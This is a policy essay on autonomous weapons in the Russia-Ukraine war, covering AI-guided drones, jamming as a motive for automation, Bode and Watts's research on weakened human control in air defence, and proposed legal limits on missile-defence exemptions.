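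These findings come from one side in the war, although they rest on physical evidence from several attacks. Summaries of the original New York Times report differ on how much the machine did. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone guided entirely by artificial intelligence, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators first directed it toward a specific place. Both accounts could be true if people chose the place and the computer chose what to hit there.

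Resistance to jamming is a more likely reason than speed for this drone's design, because a drone without an antenna has no link for a jammer to cut. The attack didn't require speed, since propane tanks don't move and the people who sent the drone could have studied the petrol station for a week. Because the drone had no link, nobody could have stopped it if a bus had pulled in.

It may not have been the first weapon of its kind to kill. In June 2026 the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe relayed a New Scientist report in which one drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said that autonomous Ukrainian drones may have killed people in a trial about two years earlier.

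Accounts of the war give other motives. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists four: needing fewer operators, getting past jamming, overcoming human limits in recognising targets, and speeding up decisions. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* stresses that Ukraine is running out of soldiers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says Ukraine wants to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in combat, but that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage.

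In an Associated Press interview in NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre argues that Ukraine has to make decisions faster than Russia does, although the article puts electronic warfare at the centre of the race. Much of this speed comes from software that passes a target from a drone to the nearest artillery unit. Dominican Republic Post reports that this cuts the process to minutes, which is long enough for an officer to look at the target. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that both sides claim to keep a person involved in the decision and that nobody outside can check this.

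| Weapon | Last human decision | Main reason for autonomy | Does speed explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Launching it into an area | Long patrols far from the operator | Partly, if radars transmit only briefly |
| Anti-ship missile | Choosing a ship or group of ships | Range, and more recently jamming | Very little |
| Drone that follows a marked target | Marking the target on the screen | Jamming | Very little |
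| Drone without an antenna | Choosing a place and a type of target | Probably jamming | No, if the target is fixed |

Armed forces would therefore probably have wanted most of these weapons even without automatic missile defence. Jamming is a separate reason to automate attack, and it may be the more important one. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because without it a weapon may stop working. It adds that mistakes are also most dangerous then, since nobody can recall the weapon.

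Losing a link does not create a deadline, though. A drone that loses contact could turn back or crash in a field, and the loss would often be one cheap drone. Both armies also fly drones that trail long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect, so an operator can stay in control in at least some of these attacks. But cables limit a drone's range, and an army that loses hundreds of drones a day to jamming will want something better. An article on the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) discusses how AI guidance could make jamming less effective. If AI guidance does this, each side will have a reason to copy the other.

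McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not dominate the battlefield as of September 2026. McAuliffe, who studies weapons technology, thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating there within a few years, and fears that the incentives to use them will push aside human decisions about targets.

### Bode and Watts on an unspoken norm

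Militaries might also come to accept automatic attack out of habit, without any new argument for it. Bode and Watts have studied how this could happen in the most detail. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, using public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, official factsheets and press reports. They described each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly the system reacts and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how much room it leaves for human control.

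They then examined five shootdowns in detail: Iran Air Flight 655, Flight 752, the two friendly aircraft that Patriot hit in 2003, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Bode and Watts found that operators had become supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex" roles. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, and then has to know the system's weaknesses, understand the situation, and decide whether to trust the computer. Several of the close-in systems in the catalogue reportedly react in about six seconds. Bode and Watts argue that more training would help but would not solve the problem.

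Bode and Watts's larger claim is about norms, or shared ideas of appropriate behaviour. They argue that the idea that a person who can barely intervene is good enough took hold through decades of software updates and routine use, each a small change from the last. No government announced it. They fear that this norm will undercut the UN talks, because diplomats may write "human control" into a treaty after armed forces have already settled on a very weak version of it. They cite a 1987 US law that allows missile defences to use lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision", a phrase that nobody has defined.

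The evidence for the claim about operators is fairly strong, and Hawley's experience with Patriot supports it. But all five cases are failures, so they can't show how often operators cope. They also include mistakes that had little to do with automation, such as the Vincennes crew's misreading of correct data.

Less evidence supports the claim about a norm. The catalogue mainly records what systems can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that the rules of engagement are usually secret and that their entries are indicative rather than definite. They also don't trace any decision to automate an attack to experience with air defence. They show that a weak idea of human control could spread from defence to attack, but not that it has.

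### Decades of automatic defence without automatic attack

A sceptic can reply that if automatic defence led to automatic attack, it should have done so by now. The Royal Navy first fitted Phalanx in 1982. In his 2014 answer to Parliament, Lord Astor said that a human assessed every target in UK operations. After 32 years of automatic guns on British warships, officers still decided what to attack.

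This is good evidence that automatic defence doesn't automatically lead to automatic attack, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because for most of that time no machine could reliably tell a military lorry from a civilian one. A missile over the sea is easy to recognise by its speed and course, and a radar by its signal, which may be why Harpy came so early. ARI points out that machine learning now lets systems look for hidden vehicles and people, as well as missiles and jets in an empty sky. If the lack of such software was the main obstacle for armed forces, that obstacle has just gone. The next few years will be a much better test of the sceptic's reply than the last forty were.

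### Barriers to expansion

Legislators or treaty negotiators could try to keep an exemption for missile defence from growing. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Barrier | What it would stop | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of exempt systems | New weapons that a government calls defensive | New software or targets for a listed system |
| An exemption only for fire at inbound munitions | Automatic fire at launchers, crews, boats and vehicles | Misidentified objects, and disputes about drones |
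| An expiry date on the exemption | An exemption that continues only because nobody has re-examined it | Routine renewal |
| A review whenever a weapon's role changes | Attack roles that arrive with an upgrade | Many changes that are each too small to require a review |

A closed list is easy to check, but one that names Phalanx covers the gun even when it fires at a boat. Officials would also have to amend the list whenever a navy bought a new gun, which gives them a reason to write the entries broadly.

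A rule that allows automatic fire only at inbound munitions restricts targets rather than equipment, so it blocks most of the ways automatic defence could lead to automatic attack. It would also answer Wesley and Poynton, because it would exclude tanks however fast the battle moves.

Expiry dates make a government justify an exemption again after it has seen how armed forces use it. H.R. 9729 puts its time limit on the wrong provision for this purpose. It would require forces to verify targets against a second source not generated solely by AI, but only for five years, while its exemption for missile defence has no time limit. The safeguard could therefore lapse and leave the exemption in place. Putting the time limit on the exemption instead would carry its own risk, since a deadlocked Congress might let permission for missile defence run out during a war. A grace period would reduce that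 risk.

Reviewing weapons when their roles change would catch an interceptor drone that learns to recognise lorries. A review should be required when a change matters to the people who might be hit, such as a new kind of target, a larger area or a longer patrol. Reviewing every software update would be too slow in a war where both sides change their drones constantly. Hardware controls are unlikely to make up for gaps in the review. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

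An inbound-munitions rule combined with a review of changed roles looks stronger than either a list or an expiry date alone. But all four barriers only limit an exemption, so they achieve little unless another rule requires human approval for attacks. The Pentagon's directive, as Work and Horowitz read it, contains no such rule. H.R. 9729 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, but an army might satisfy that with a supervisor who oversees attacks without approving them.

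ARI argues that limits are much harder to add once a weapon is in service, because by then companies depend on the contracts and units have planned around it. Saxon proposes that engineers design autonomous weapons to work slowly enough for people to reason about what they are doing. A gun designed this way would be too slow to stop a missile, but the demand is reasonable for most attacks, where the attacker sets the pace.

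None of the four barriers does much about habit. Bode and Watts want states to disclose how crews actually use automated weapons, so that others can judge whether the human role is real. A useful figure would be how often crews reject the machine's recommendations. A rate near zero could mean that approval has become a formality, or that the machine is nearly always right. Armed forces could find out which by giving crews some deliberately wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many they stop.
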